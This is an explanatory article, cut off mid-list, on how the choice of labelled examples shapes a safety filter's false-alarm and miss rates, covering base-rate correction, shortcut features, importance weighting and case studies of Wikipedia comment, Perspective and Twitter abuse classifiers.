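# How the choice of training examples sets a safety filter's false-alarm and miss rates

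## How a labelled sample turns into false alarms and misses

A safety filter is a learned classifier that checks something before it takes effect, such as a comment before a website publishes it, a request before a chatbot answers it, or a robot's planned movement before the motors turn. The filter can block the item, flag it for a person or replace it with something harmless. To build one, people, or sometimes other models, label a collection of examples as harmful or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the filter until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The choice of examples largely determines how often the finished filter stops harmless things (false alarms) and how often it lets harmful ones through (misses). People often choose the examples for other reasons, such as the cost of labelling, without deciding what either rate should be.

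### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most filters give each input a score between 0 and 1, which their builders read as the probability that the input is harmful. The filter stops an input when its score reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. A false alarm is a harmless input that the filter stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all harmless inputs that it stops. A miss is a harmful input that the filter lets through, and the miss rate is the share of all harmful inputs that it lets through. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses.

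Engineers who build monitors for self-driving cars and drones face the same trade-off. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) treat a miss as a loss of safety and a needless alarm as a loss of availability, the system's ability to do its job. Their measures average over inputs, weighting each by how likely it is in operation, because an error rate depends on the inputs as well as the filter. A spam filter that stops 1% of the harmless mail in a law office may stop a much larger share in a pharmacy, where harmless mail often mentions drugs.

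Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, also depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs in a population or sample that are harmful. If a filter has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, and 100 of 10,000 inputs are harmful, it flags 90 harmful inputs and 495 harmless ones, so its precision is 15%. On a test set of the same size that is half harmful, the same filter with the same error rates flags 4,500 harmful inputs and 250 harmless ones, so its precision is 95%.

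### Choosing what to label

Labelling costs money, so builders label only some of the inputs they could. The sampling distribution gives the probability that each possible input enters the labelled set.

On-distribution sampling draws inputs at random from those the filter will receive in use. An office that wants a spam filter might label every thousandth message that reaches its mail server. Uniform coverage spreads labels evenly over the space of possible inputs, however rarely each occurs. A maker of robot vacuum cleaners could train a stair detector on the same number of readings from every square of a floor plan, although the robot spends most of its time in the hallway. In adversarial sampling, people or programs try to make the filter fail, and the builders label the inputs these attempts turn up. Parents might offer their children a reward for every banned site that gets past the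 home web filter, then add those sites to its training set.

Real collections combine and modify these methods. Researchers labelled a random sample of Wikipedia comments and a second sample written by blocked users. OpenAI's moderation filter relied on active learning, in which the current model's scores determine which inputs people label next. In reinforcement learning, a safety critic estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure later, and it learns from the situations an agent's behaviour happened to produce.

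Because harmful inputs are rare, filter builders have reason to avoid purely random samples. If one input in a hundred is harmful, finding a thousand harmful examples means labelling about a hundred thousand inputs. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, faced the same problem in studying wars. Of their 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, only 1,042 (0.34%) were of pairs at war. They showed that a researcher can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, save as much as 99% of the variable cost of collecting data, and lose little. They found little value in collecting more than about two to five times as many peaceful cases as wars. Over-sampling the rare class is therefore statistically sound, but their method includes a later correction for it, which a filter builder can easily leave out.

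### The base-rate correction

Suppose that the labelled set and the inputs in use differ in their base rates and in nothing else. The harmful examples are a fair draw from the harmful inputs in use, and the harmless examples a fair draw from the harmless ones. Bayes' rule is simplest here in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. For an input x it reads:

odds of harm given x = [P(x | harmful) ÷ P(x | harmless)] × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)]

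The first bracket measures how much more often x turns up among harmful inputs than among harmless ones, and by assumption it is the same in training and in use. Write the equation once for each population, divide one by the other, and that bracket cancels:

odds in use = odds in training × (base-rate odds in use ÷ base-rate odds in training)

A filter might be trained on a sample that is half harmful and then used where 1% of inputs are harmful. The base-rate odds are 1 in training and 1/99 in use. A score of 0.5 means training odds of 1, which become 1/99 in use, so about one in a hundred inputs with that score is harmful. Even a score of 0.9 corresponds to only about an 8% chance of harm. An input has an even chance of being harmful when its training odds are 99, which is a score of 0.99.

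The effect on the error rates can be large. In a simple example, all the evidence in an input is a single number, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless inputs and on 3 for harmful ones. Two teams train the best possible filter on this evidence and leave the probability threshold at 0.5. They differ only in the share of harmful examples in their labelled samples.

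| Harmful share of training set | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Errors in 10,000 inputs, 100 of them harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 661 false alarms, 7 misses |
| 1% | 0.12% | 51% | 12 false alarms, 51 misses |

Each filter makes the fewest errors possible on its own training mix. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake, which helps show how the filters differ. If correct decisions carry no penalty, the best threshold on the true probability of harm is the penalty for a false alarm divided by the sum of the penalties for a false alarm and a miss. The first team's filter acts at a true probability of 1%, so it treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be right for bomb threats and is probably absurd for mild rudeness, but the labelling budget set it in both cases.

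The correction appears in several literatures. In logistic regression a filter adds up weighted features and a constant, then squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1. King and Zeng, building on older results in epidemiology and econometrics, corrected only the constant, by subtracting

ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the share of harmful cases in the population and ȳ their share in the sample. For the filter with half harmful data this is ln 99, or about 4.6. Elkan proved an equivalent formula for any classifier whose probabilities are right for its training base rate.

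Both need the base rate in use, which may be unknown. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimated it from unlabelled inputs. Their procedure starts with the training base rate as its estimate, corrects every score to match, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each of two artificial classes and applied it to sets with other mixes. Where the true share of one class was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true share gave 94.0%, so the overshoot of 4.7 points lost only 0.4 points of accuracy. At a base rate of 1%, an error of that size would be nearly five times the base rate.

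### Shortcuts

The derivation assumes that the examples of each class are drawn at random from that class, and builders break this assumption without noticing. King and Zeng warned of this with the example of a researcher who compares liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random selection of Americans who do not have the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the others in having sought care, found a specialist and taken the right tests, so a classifier trained on these people will partly learn to recognise those who go to the doctor. King and Zeng suggested drawing the comparison group from people who took the same test and turned out not to have the disease.

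In text filters, single words play the same role as the hospital. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted labels in 159,686 Wikipedia comments. Overall, 9.6% were labelled toxic, compared with 57.4% of those containing "gay". Models they trained on skewed data classified "She makes me happy to be gay" as abusive. That sentence is a harmless look-alike, meaning a harmless input that shares words or form with harmful ones. The models had learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label well in the sample but badly in use.

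An invented example shows why no choice of threshold fixes this. Suppose a filter uses only two features of a comment, whether it contains an insult and whether it contains the word "gay". In use, it scores 10,000 comments, 100 of them harmful. A team labels all 100 harmful comments and 100 harmless ones, but takes the harmless ones from a gaming forum where insults are banter and "gay" rarely appears. A comment's score is the share of labelled comments with the same combination of features that are harmful.

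| Comment contains | Harmful (in use and labelled) | Harmless in use | True chance of harm | Harmless in labelled set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult only | 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 0.67 |
| "Gay" only | 10 | 990 | 1% | 2 | 0.83 |
| Both | 20 | 10 | 67% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 20 | 8,850 | 0.2% | 72 | 0.22 |

Comments with the word alone now score higher than comments with an insult alone, although they are fifty times less likely to be harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter produces 1,050 false alarms and 20 misses. Raising the threshold to 0.7 releases the comments with an insult alone, which leaves 1,000 false alarms and increases the misses to 70. At 0.9, there are 10 false alarms and 80 misses. A filter that ranked the two kinds correctly could stop all comments containing an insult and no others, with 60 false alarms and 30 misses. No threshold brings the first filter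 close to that result. The base-rate correction lowers the score for an insult alone from 0.67 to 0.02 and the score for the word alone from 0.83 to 0.05, so the order is still wrong.

If the team had drawn its 100 harmless comments at random from use, about ten would have contained the word alone and, on average, 0.5 would have contained an insult alone. The scores would have been about 0.5 for the word and 0.99 for the insult. These are also too high, but correcting for the base rate gives exactly the true values of 1% and 50%.

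### Regions with no labels

A labelled set may also contain no examples from some part of the input space, such as comments in Welsh or sensor readings from a wet floor. The filter still scores these inputs, by extrapolation. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that, across eight datasets of images and text, outputs drifted towards a constant as inputs moved further from the training data. This was more regular than the erratic, overconfident behaviour usually expected of neural networks. The constant was close to the best guess possible without using the input, which for a classifier with the standard training objective is the base rate of the training set. Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals and the network's built-in constants dominate the output.

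If safety filters follow this pattern, the mix of labels also affects how they score unfamiliar inputs. When half the training examples are harmful, the filter's scores on these inputs would drift towards 0.5, the usual threshold. With only 1% harmful examples, they would drift towards 0.01, and the filter would pass nearly all unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues report a tendency with exceptions, including adversarial inputs. That exception is important because people deliberately try to get past safety filters.

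Shifting the scores cannot help where the filter gives harmful and harmless comments the same score. If harmful and harmless Welsh comments both score about 0.5, they will both score about 0.01 after the correction. Separating them requires labelled Welsh comments, which random sampling from real traffic supplies slowly or never. This is the main argument for uniform coverage and adversarial sampling, although both methods move the labelled set further from the mix of comments in real traffic.

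### Shifting, resetting and weighting

Shifting the score by the base-rate formula takes almost no work, but it requires scores that behave like probabilities, and many do not. Elkan noted that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, usually rank inputs correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme, and he advised finding their threshold by trial. He was also sceptical of rebalancing the training set to make a classifier more or less cautious. For Bayesian and decision-tree learners, he recommended training on the data as they come and adjusting at the decision step.

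To find the threshold by trial, builders need a calibration sample, the inputs on which they set it. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, did this for a system that warns drivers. At its core, the method scores a set of situations known to be dangerous and places the threshold so that only a chosen share of them would pass without a warning. As few as 20 dangerous examples are enough to guarantee a miss rate of 5%. The guarantee holds however poor the score is, but a poor score causes more false alarms. The invented comment filter, for instance, can already reach a miss rate of 20%, but with 1,050 false alarms.

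The guarantee on a threshold's error rate assumes that each new case is exchangeable with the calibration sample, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely. A threshold set on attackers' inputs therefore has no such guarantee on ordinary traffic. If 1% of inputs are harmful, finding 20 harmful examples by random sampling requires labelling about 2,000 inputs.

Weighting changes the training itself. Each labelled example counts in proportion to its importance weight, which is its probability in use divided by its probability in the labelled set. In the comment example, harmless comments with the word "gay" alone make up 9.9% of use and 1% of the labelled set, so each gets a weight of 9.9. Harmful examples get 0.02, and harmless comments with an insult alone get 0.04. The weighted scores are 1% for the word alone and 50% for the insult alone, which is the right order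 and one that no shift or threshold could achieve. But two comments now represent 990, so one wrong label among them would badly distort the scores, and weighting could not help at all if the set contained no such comments.

Zhang and colleagues tried weighting 1.8 million comments from another platform. On a test made by inserting identity words into template sentences, false alarms fell from 3.5% to 0.1% and misses from 6.8% to 6.1%. On ordinary test comments, the filter became slightly worse at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. This is unsurprising, since the weights are meant to make the sample resemble an ideal population in which identity words carry no information about toxicity, and real traffic may differ.

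### Why weights fade in neural networks

Weighting has a long record with small models, which cannot fit every example, so the weights affect which errors they make. A large neural network can often fit all its training examples, leaving no training errors for the weights to shift. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small pictures, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of one animal. Early in training, networks with more weight on dogs labelled more of the test pictures as dogs. After many passes through the data, most of the differently weighted networks had converged on similar answers. The same happened with BERT, a language model, when it was trained to recognise paraphrases.

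Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. Under the usual loss (the measure of error that training reduces), a simple linear classifier that can separate the classes ends up with its boundary where the gap to the nearest examples on either side is widest. Extra copies of an example don't change that gap, so they don't move the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalised this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, with results that extend to some non-linear networks. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended it to methods that keep changing the weights during training. In networks large enough to fit all the training data, these methods also produce nearly the same result as unweighted training.

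Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, disputed the conclusion that importance weights are incompatible with large networks, and attributed the problem to the loss function. The standard loss shrinks exponentially as an example moves further onto the correct side of the boundary, so the points nearest the boundary end up dominating. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights keep their influence. In their experiments, this beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9% in test accuracy.

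Other remedies work less reliably. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, restored part of the weights' effect. How much it restored depended on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to the population in use. Vo (2025) repeated the experiments in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* and found that the penalty helped with balanced classes but made no difference with unbalanced ones. Vo also tested weights against a change in the kinds of animal and vehicle within each class. The gains were negligible, but this is weak evidence because every model in that test scored about 50%, even the one trained without any such change.

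Stopping training early is the other way to keep the effect of weighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could distinguish the common digits by step 40 but could not distinguish the rare ones from each other until step 183. With weights, it was learning all the distinctions together by step 70. In their mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

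How much example weights affect a working filter depends on how long its builders train it. Byrd and Lipton note that people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, whereas the most heavily weighted versions took over a hundred to settle, so the effect of the weights may well persist in a briefly tuned text filter. They also found that removing examples of one class had a lasting effect on the networks' answers, while weighting did not. Adding examples can also move the boundary. For a large network trained to the end, reweighting the examples therefore can't easily undo the choice of which inputs to label.

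## Wikipedia comments: a random sample and a sample from blocked users

Wikipedia editors discuss their work on the talk pages attached to articles and user pages, and sometimes insult one another there. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) set out to measure how often this happened in 63 million comments written between 2004 and 2015. Labelling every comment by hand would have cost far too much, so they labelled a small part, trained a classifier on it, and used the classifier to score the rest.

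The researchers first drew 37,611 comments at random. About ten paid online workers judged each comment, and it counted as an attack if most of them called it one. Only 0.9% of the comments, about 340, were attacks, which is few for a classifier that has to learn the many ways people insult each other. They therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. The combined set of 115,737 comments contained 11.7% attacks, thirteen times the share in the random sample.

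### The equal-error threshold

The researchers trained their classifiers on the combined set but chose the threshold using only random comments. They wanted the classifier to flag the same share of comments that people would call attacks. This happens when false alarms and misses are equal in number, so they named it the equal-error threshold, which was a score of 0.425. At that threshold, precision and recall (the share of attacks that the classifier catches) were both 0.63. The two are always equal at an equal-error threshold because there are as many flagged comments as actual attacks.

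The classifier missed 37% of attacks and flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments. But harmless comments outnumbered attacks by about 110 to 1, so the classifier made about as many false alarms as misses.

That balance holds only at the base rate the researchers used to set it. The table applies the same two error rates to 100,000 comments from each mix.

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision |
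|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (random sample) | 567 | 333 | 337 | 0.63 |
| 11.7% (combined set) | 7,371 | 4,329 | 300 | 0.96 |

In the combined sample, the classifier would flag 7.7% of comments, although 11.7% are attacks. To make false alarms equal misses there, the researchers would have had to lower the threshold. On ordinary talk pages, that lower threshold would have produced more false alarms than misses, making the estimated number of attacks too high.

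The choice of sample also affected their estimate of how often moderators respond to attacks. For 11.3% of the flagged comments, Wikipedia's moderators warned or blocked the author within a week. Since only 63% of flagged comments were real attacks, Wulczyn and colleagues divided by 0.63 and estimated that a warning or block followed 17.9% of attacks. If they had used the precision from the combined mix, their estimate would have been about 12%.

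### Why the error rates may not carry over

The table uses the same two error rates for both mixes, but the rates probably differ. Many of the blocked users were probably in the middle of a quarrel when they wrote the sampled comments, so even their harmless comments are likely to contain more sarcasm and swearing than usual. The classifier would then stop more than 0.34% of those harmless comments, and precision would be below 0.96. The miss rate could be higher, but it could also be lower, since attacks that led to a block may be unusually blatant.

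The base-rate correction also assumes that examples were over-sampled by outcome, as King and Zeng's wars were, but Wulczyn and colleagues selected comments by author. The workers who labelled the comments saw only the text, so the same text has the same chance of being labelled an attack in either sample, and a classifier that made perfect use of the text would need no correction. The base-rate formula would move the score for an even chance of harm from 0.5 to about 0.94. The threshold of 0.425 shows no sign of such a large shift. But the comparison is loose, because this classifier's score predicts the share of workers who would call a comment an attack.

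A single threshold causes a similar problem when researchers compare groups with different base rates. In 2015, the classifier flagged 3.1% of comments by anonymous users and 0.5% of those by registered users, a sixfold gap. If the overall error rates held in both groups, the true shares would be about 4.4% and 0.3%, a much wider gap. Wulczyn and colleagues found that the classifier's estimates for such groups were in line with human labels, but the fifth of the random sample they set aside for testing contains only about 70 attacks.

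*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a toxicity detector's errors in online communities that discuss AI. In a sample from polarised communities, the detector's 22 misses and 25 false alarms nearly cancelled out. In general AI communities, where toxic posts are rarer, it flagged 3.1% of posts, while people had labelled only 1.8% as toxic. Correcting for these errors widened the measured gap in toxicity between the two kinds of community.

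### False alarms on identity words

Thain and Dixon worked at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that also trained classifiers to find toxic comments on talk pages. Toxicity is a broader category than personal attacks and covers anything rude enough to make people leave a discussion. Dixon, Li and colleagues reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) that early versions of the classifiers gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Slides from a 2019 Jigsaw talk list a score of 0.82 for an announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival and 0.46 for a plain definition of the word "Muslim".

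Dixon and colleagues traced these false alarms to their training set of 127,820 comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that 57.4% of comments containing the word were toxic.

That share reflects both how people use the word and how the comments were sampled. Suppose the word were as common among toxic comments, and among harmless ones, as it was in the training set, but only 1% of comments were toxic, roughly the share of attacks on ordinary talk pages. Then about 11% of comments containing "gay" would be toxic. That is still far above the 1% average, because people use the word as an insult, but the word alone would no longer push a comment's score above a threshold near 0.5. This is only a calculation, because Dixon and colleagues did not train a classifier on random comments alone.

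To fix this, they added harmless examples containing each of the most affected words until the share of toxic ones fell to the average for the whole set. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. Harmless comments with these words were scarce, which had caused the problem, so they used passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed that these were harmless. They had 1,000 passages labelled as a check, and 99.5% were harmless. In total, they added 4,620 passages, which enlarged the training set by 3.6%.

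To test it, they trained ten networks on the original comments, ten with the chosen passages added and ten with the same number of random passages from Wikipedia articles added. They ran all thirty on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity words into templates. They then added up the differences between each word's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the chosen passages and rose to 77.72 with the random ones, so the improvement came from the choice of text. The corresponding total for misses also fell with the chosen passages, from 36.73 to 30.73. On ordinary talk-page comments, the networks trained with the chosen passages ranked toxic comments above harmless ones almost exactly as well as those trained only on the original comments.

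These totals measure how evenly errors are spread across identity words. A classifier that stopped half of all harmless sentences for every identity word would have a perfect false-alarm total of zero. The repaired networks' false-alarm rates still varied considerably from word to word.

### Perspective, early and late

Jigsaw used the same repair in Perspective, a free online service that it launched in 2017 to score short texts for toxicity. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which was trained with the added text. One of their measures is the probability that a toxic comment that doesn't mention a group scores higher than a harmless one that does. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

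| Identity word in template sentences | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| "homosexual" | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| "gay" | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| "lesbian" | 0.67 | 0.98 |

In the first model, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else. No threshold could have separated the two kinds of sentence, as with the insults and the word "gay" in the invented comment filter.

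Borkan and colleagues also tested both models on real comments from online forums, using a new set of 1.8 million labeled for toxicity. The gains were smaller here and appeared mainly in comments under 100 characters, the lengths at which Jigsaw had added most of its harmless text. Results for comments of all lengths barely changed. Even among short comments, scores did not improve for those about Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no text. The added text helped mainly with comments similar to it in length and subject, and builders of chatbot filters later faced the same limit when they added harmless examples that resembled harmful ones to their own training sets.

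By 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, and researchers had come to use it as a standard measure of toxicity. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service. They point out that Jigsaw normalised its scores on a set that was half toxic, a mix unlike any real forum. Researchers often counted a text as toxic at a score of 0.7. Even if 0.7 were an accurate probability for the balanced set, it would mean only about a 2% chance of toxicity on a forum where 1% of comments are toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the models without announcing every change.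 When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

Jigsaw's labelled comments will stay in use after the service closes. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from three public contests that Jigsaw ran. Its documentation includes a warning about bias against minorities.

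### Whether current models still do this

Identity words were still causing false alarms in 2024, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial services for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). They sorted a sample of each service's false alarms by cause. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% of the sampled false alarms from Perspective and 15% to 27% of those from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI services. Perspective's lower share may be a lasting effect of Jigsaw's repair, but the other companies disclose too little about their training data for a proper comparison.

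Perspective's overall error rates depended heavily on the test. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written sentences with subtle hate, it flagged 1.2% of harmless sentences and missed 75.4% of hateful ones. On HateXplain, a set of short posts written by people, it flagged 42.3% of harmless posts and missed 20.6% of hateful ones. It still tended to score ToxiGen's hateful sentences higher than its harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones.

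The effect also persists in small classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on 160,000 of the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues had released. On the measure in the table above, the model scored 0.80 for comments mentioning gay or lesbian people and 0.76 for those mentioning Black people. Giving each group its own threshold barely reduced the excess error rate on comments about white people, from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, and increased the excess for Muslims.

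Surana also tried weighting the examples so that rare groups counted for more. This raised the value for gay and lesbian people to 0.92. The model had made only two passes over the data, so this effect fits Byrd and Lipton's suggestion that weights may keep their influence in briefly trained text filters. But toxic comments about several groups now ranked lower, which makes misses more likely. The weighted model also scored a handful of harmless comments about gay and lesbian people above 0.99, while the unweighted model scored none that high.

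General-purpose language models can also filter text when prompted, without any training on labelled comments. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gives the example of a sentence whose writer describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged it, while Gemma-2-9B passed it. This is weak evidence about the effect of identity words, since Llama flagged 85% of all harmless texts in Hu's tests and Mistral flagged 40%. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that roughly half of the false alarms by OpenAI's GPT-4o were on comments without any offensive term, so offensive vocabulary does not fully explain such errors either.

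In the most recent test, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four Chinese language models sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, and the gaps in false alarms between groups largely disappeared. GLM-5.3-Flash had at first shown a false-alarm rate of 10.4% on harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for other groups. But 8 of those 13 false alarms were on slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, which the test set includes for only some groups. MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech in order to object to it, whichever group the quotation was about.

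The larger differences were now in the miss rates. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them, Hy4 Preview, allowed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but flagged the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song then added to the prompt a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps narrowed to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but changes this small could be due to chance.

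## Tweets collected by keyword: false alarms on sport and misses on plain words

Wulczyn and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia comments, then added comments from blocked users. Many researchers who studied Twitter skipped the random sample and relied on focused sampling, which means collecting inputs by keywords, topics or authors chosen because harm is common among them.

Random samples would have cost too much to label, because abuse is rare on Twitter too. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. Later random samples fit that range. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had people label 240,000 random tweets from one day in 2022, and on average 0.7% were hateful. For *NaijaHate* (2024), annotators labelled about 30,000 random Nigerian tweets and found 0.16% hateful.

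### Seventeen search terms

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, built a set of tweets that soon became the most widely used for training abuse detectors. They first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and other terms used about minorities, and noted which words often appeared in hateful tweets and a few users who posted many of them. They then used Twitter's search service for two months to collect tweets with 17 terms, including insults such as "feminazi", the names of online quarrels such as "gamergate", and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian cookery contest *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets.

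The searches returned 136,052 tweets. Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. Almost a third of the labelled set was hateful, at least ten times the estimated share on Twitter. They expected the searches to also find harmless tweets that resemble hateful ones, since a word like "muslims" appears in both racist and innocent tweets. But they also noticed that many of the sexist tweets came from people watching *My Kitchen Rules*, which they called a "sampling effect".

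A few users wrote most of the sexist and racist tweets in the set. Waseem and Hovy counted 613 users who had written sexist tweets but only 9 who had written racist ones. Wiegand and colleagues found that more than 70% of the sexist tweets came from two accounts, and 99% of the racist ones from a single account. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising one person's style or favourite subjects. Two other teams gave their classifiers information about each tweet's author and reported good results, but they tested them only on this set.

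### Why football looked abusive

Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in Waseem and Hovy's tweets by pointwise mutual information to see what a classifier might learn from them. This measure compares how often a word appears in abusive tweets with how often it would appear there if word and label were unrelated. "Commentator" ranked first and "football" third, with "announcer", "sport" and "driver" also in the top ten. The set has many tweets about whether women should commentate on football and few ordinary tweets about the game. Wiegand and colleagues also ranked the words in a 2018 set by Founta and colleagues, who had started from random tweets and then raised the share of abuse. The top ten words in that set were all insults, swear words or slurs.

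Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them. The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive. Even if the classifier caught all of those, its false-alarm rate on this sample was at least 68% and its precision was at most about 7%.

None of the 17 search terms concerns sport. The football tweets must have entered the set because they contained some other term or because of who wrote them, and an ordinary tweet about last night's match could not have entered it. This selection harms the classifier by leaving out the kinds of tweets the searches didn't reach. As with the comments from blocked users, it does not in itself distort the labels. The classifier, a fast and simple type called FastText, combines evidence from individual words. It could therefore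 apply the weight it had learned for "football" in arguments about women to tweets that are only about football. A base-rate correction would not fix the ranking, just as it did not for the word "gay" in the invented comment filter.

The usual test hides this problem because it uses tweets held out from the same collection. On these tweets, the classifier had an F1 score of 80.5. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, and is averaged here over the abusive and harmless classes. Removing 25 topic words such as "football" and "announcer" lowered the score to 74.7, and removing the 17 search terms lowered it to 76.3. The topic words had raised the score on tweets with the same bias but caused false alarms on other tweets.

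### Testing on someone else's data

Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on a set that other people collected. They trained the same type of classifier on each of six sets and tested it on the other five. The table gives the F1 scores for four of the sets. The first two began with random samples, and researchers chose search terms or topics for the last two.

| Trained on | Same set | Wikipedia comments | Founta's tweets | Waseem and Hovy's tweets | Facebook posts |
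|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 88.2 | – | 85.8 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta's tweets | 87.3 | 84.7 | – | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 80.5 | 61.2 | 60.9 | – | 55.2 |
| Facebook posts | 70.4 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 59.2 | – |

The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets lost about 20 points on the two sets that began with random samples, while classifiers trained on either of those sets lost less than 3 points on the other. Wiegand and colleagues attribute this to sampling, but the table only partly supports them. The classifiers trained on the two randomly sampled sets also lost more than 20 points on the focused sets, so some of the difficulty lies in the test data. And the classifier trained on Facebook posts, which came from pages on contentious topics, did almost as well on Wikipedia comments as on Facebook posts. Still, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) report in *Hidden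 behind the obvious* that across several studies, F1 most often fell by 20 to 40 points on a new dataset.

Wiegand and colleagues suggest repairing the dataset by adding random tweets that contain the suspicious words, as Dixon and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages that contained identity words. A limit on the number of tweets per author would deal with the prolific accounts. Wiegand and colleagues warn that adding tweets for four sports words would leave many other biased words in place.

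### Hate in plain words

Other researchers searched for slurs instead of topics, which creates the opposite problem. Hateful tweets in plain words rarely enter the set, so a classifier has little chance to learn them. Yin and Zubiaga counted slurs and swear words in two sets of tweets. Davidson and colleagues had collected one of them with a list of hate terms, and only 22 of its 1,430 hateful tweets (1.5%) contained no slur or swear word. In Founta's set, 2,292 of the 4,965 hateful tweets (46%) contained none.

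*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) describes choosing which tweets to label as a trade-off between prevalence and coverage. Prevalence is the share of labelled tweets that are hateful, and it determines how much each hateful example costs. Coverage is how much of the variety of real hate the set contains. Random sampling gives the best coverage but very low prevalence, while searching for a list of slurs gives high prevalence but poor coverage.

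For a compromise they turned to pooling, a method that researchers have long used to test search engines. Nobody can judge every document on the web for relevance, so judges read only the documents that at least one of several search engines ranks highly. Rahman and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. They collected a large random sample of tweets, without any keywords.
2. They took five types of classifier, from logistic regression to BERT, and trained each on five older datasets, including Waseem and Hovy's.
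3. Every trained classifier scored every tweet in the random sample.
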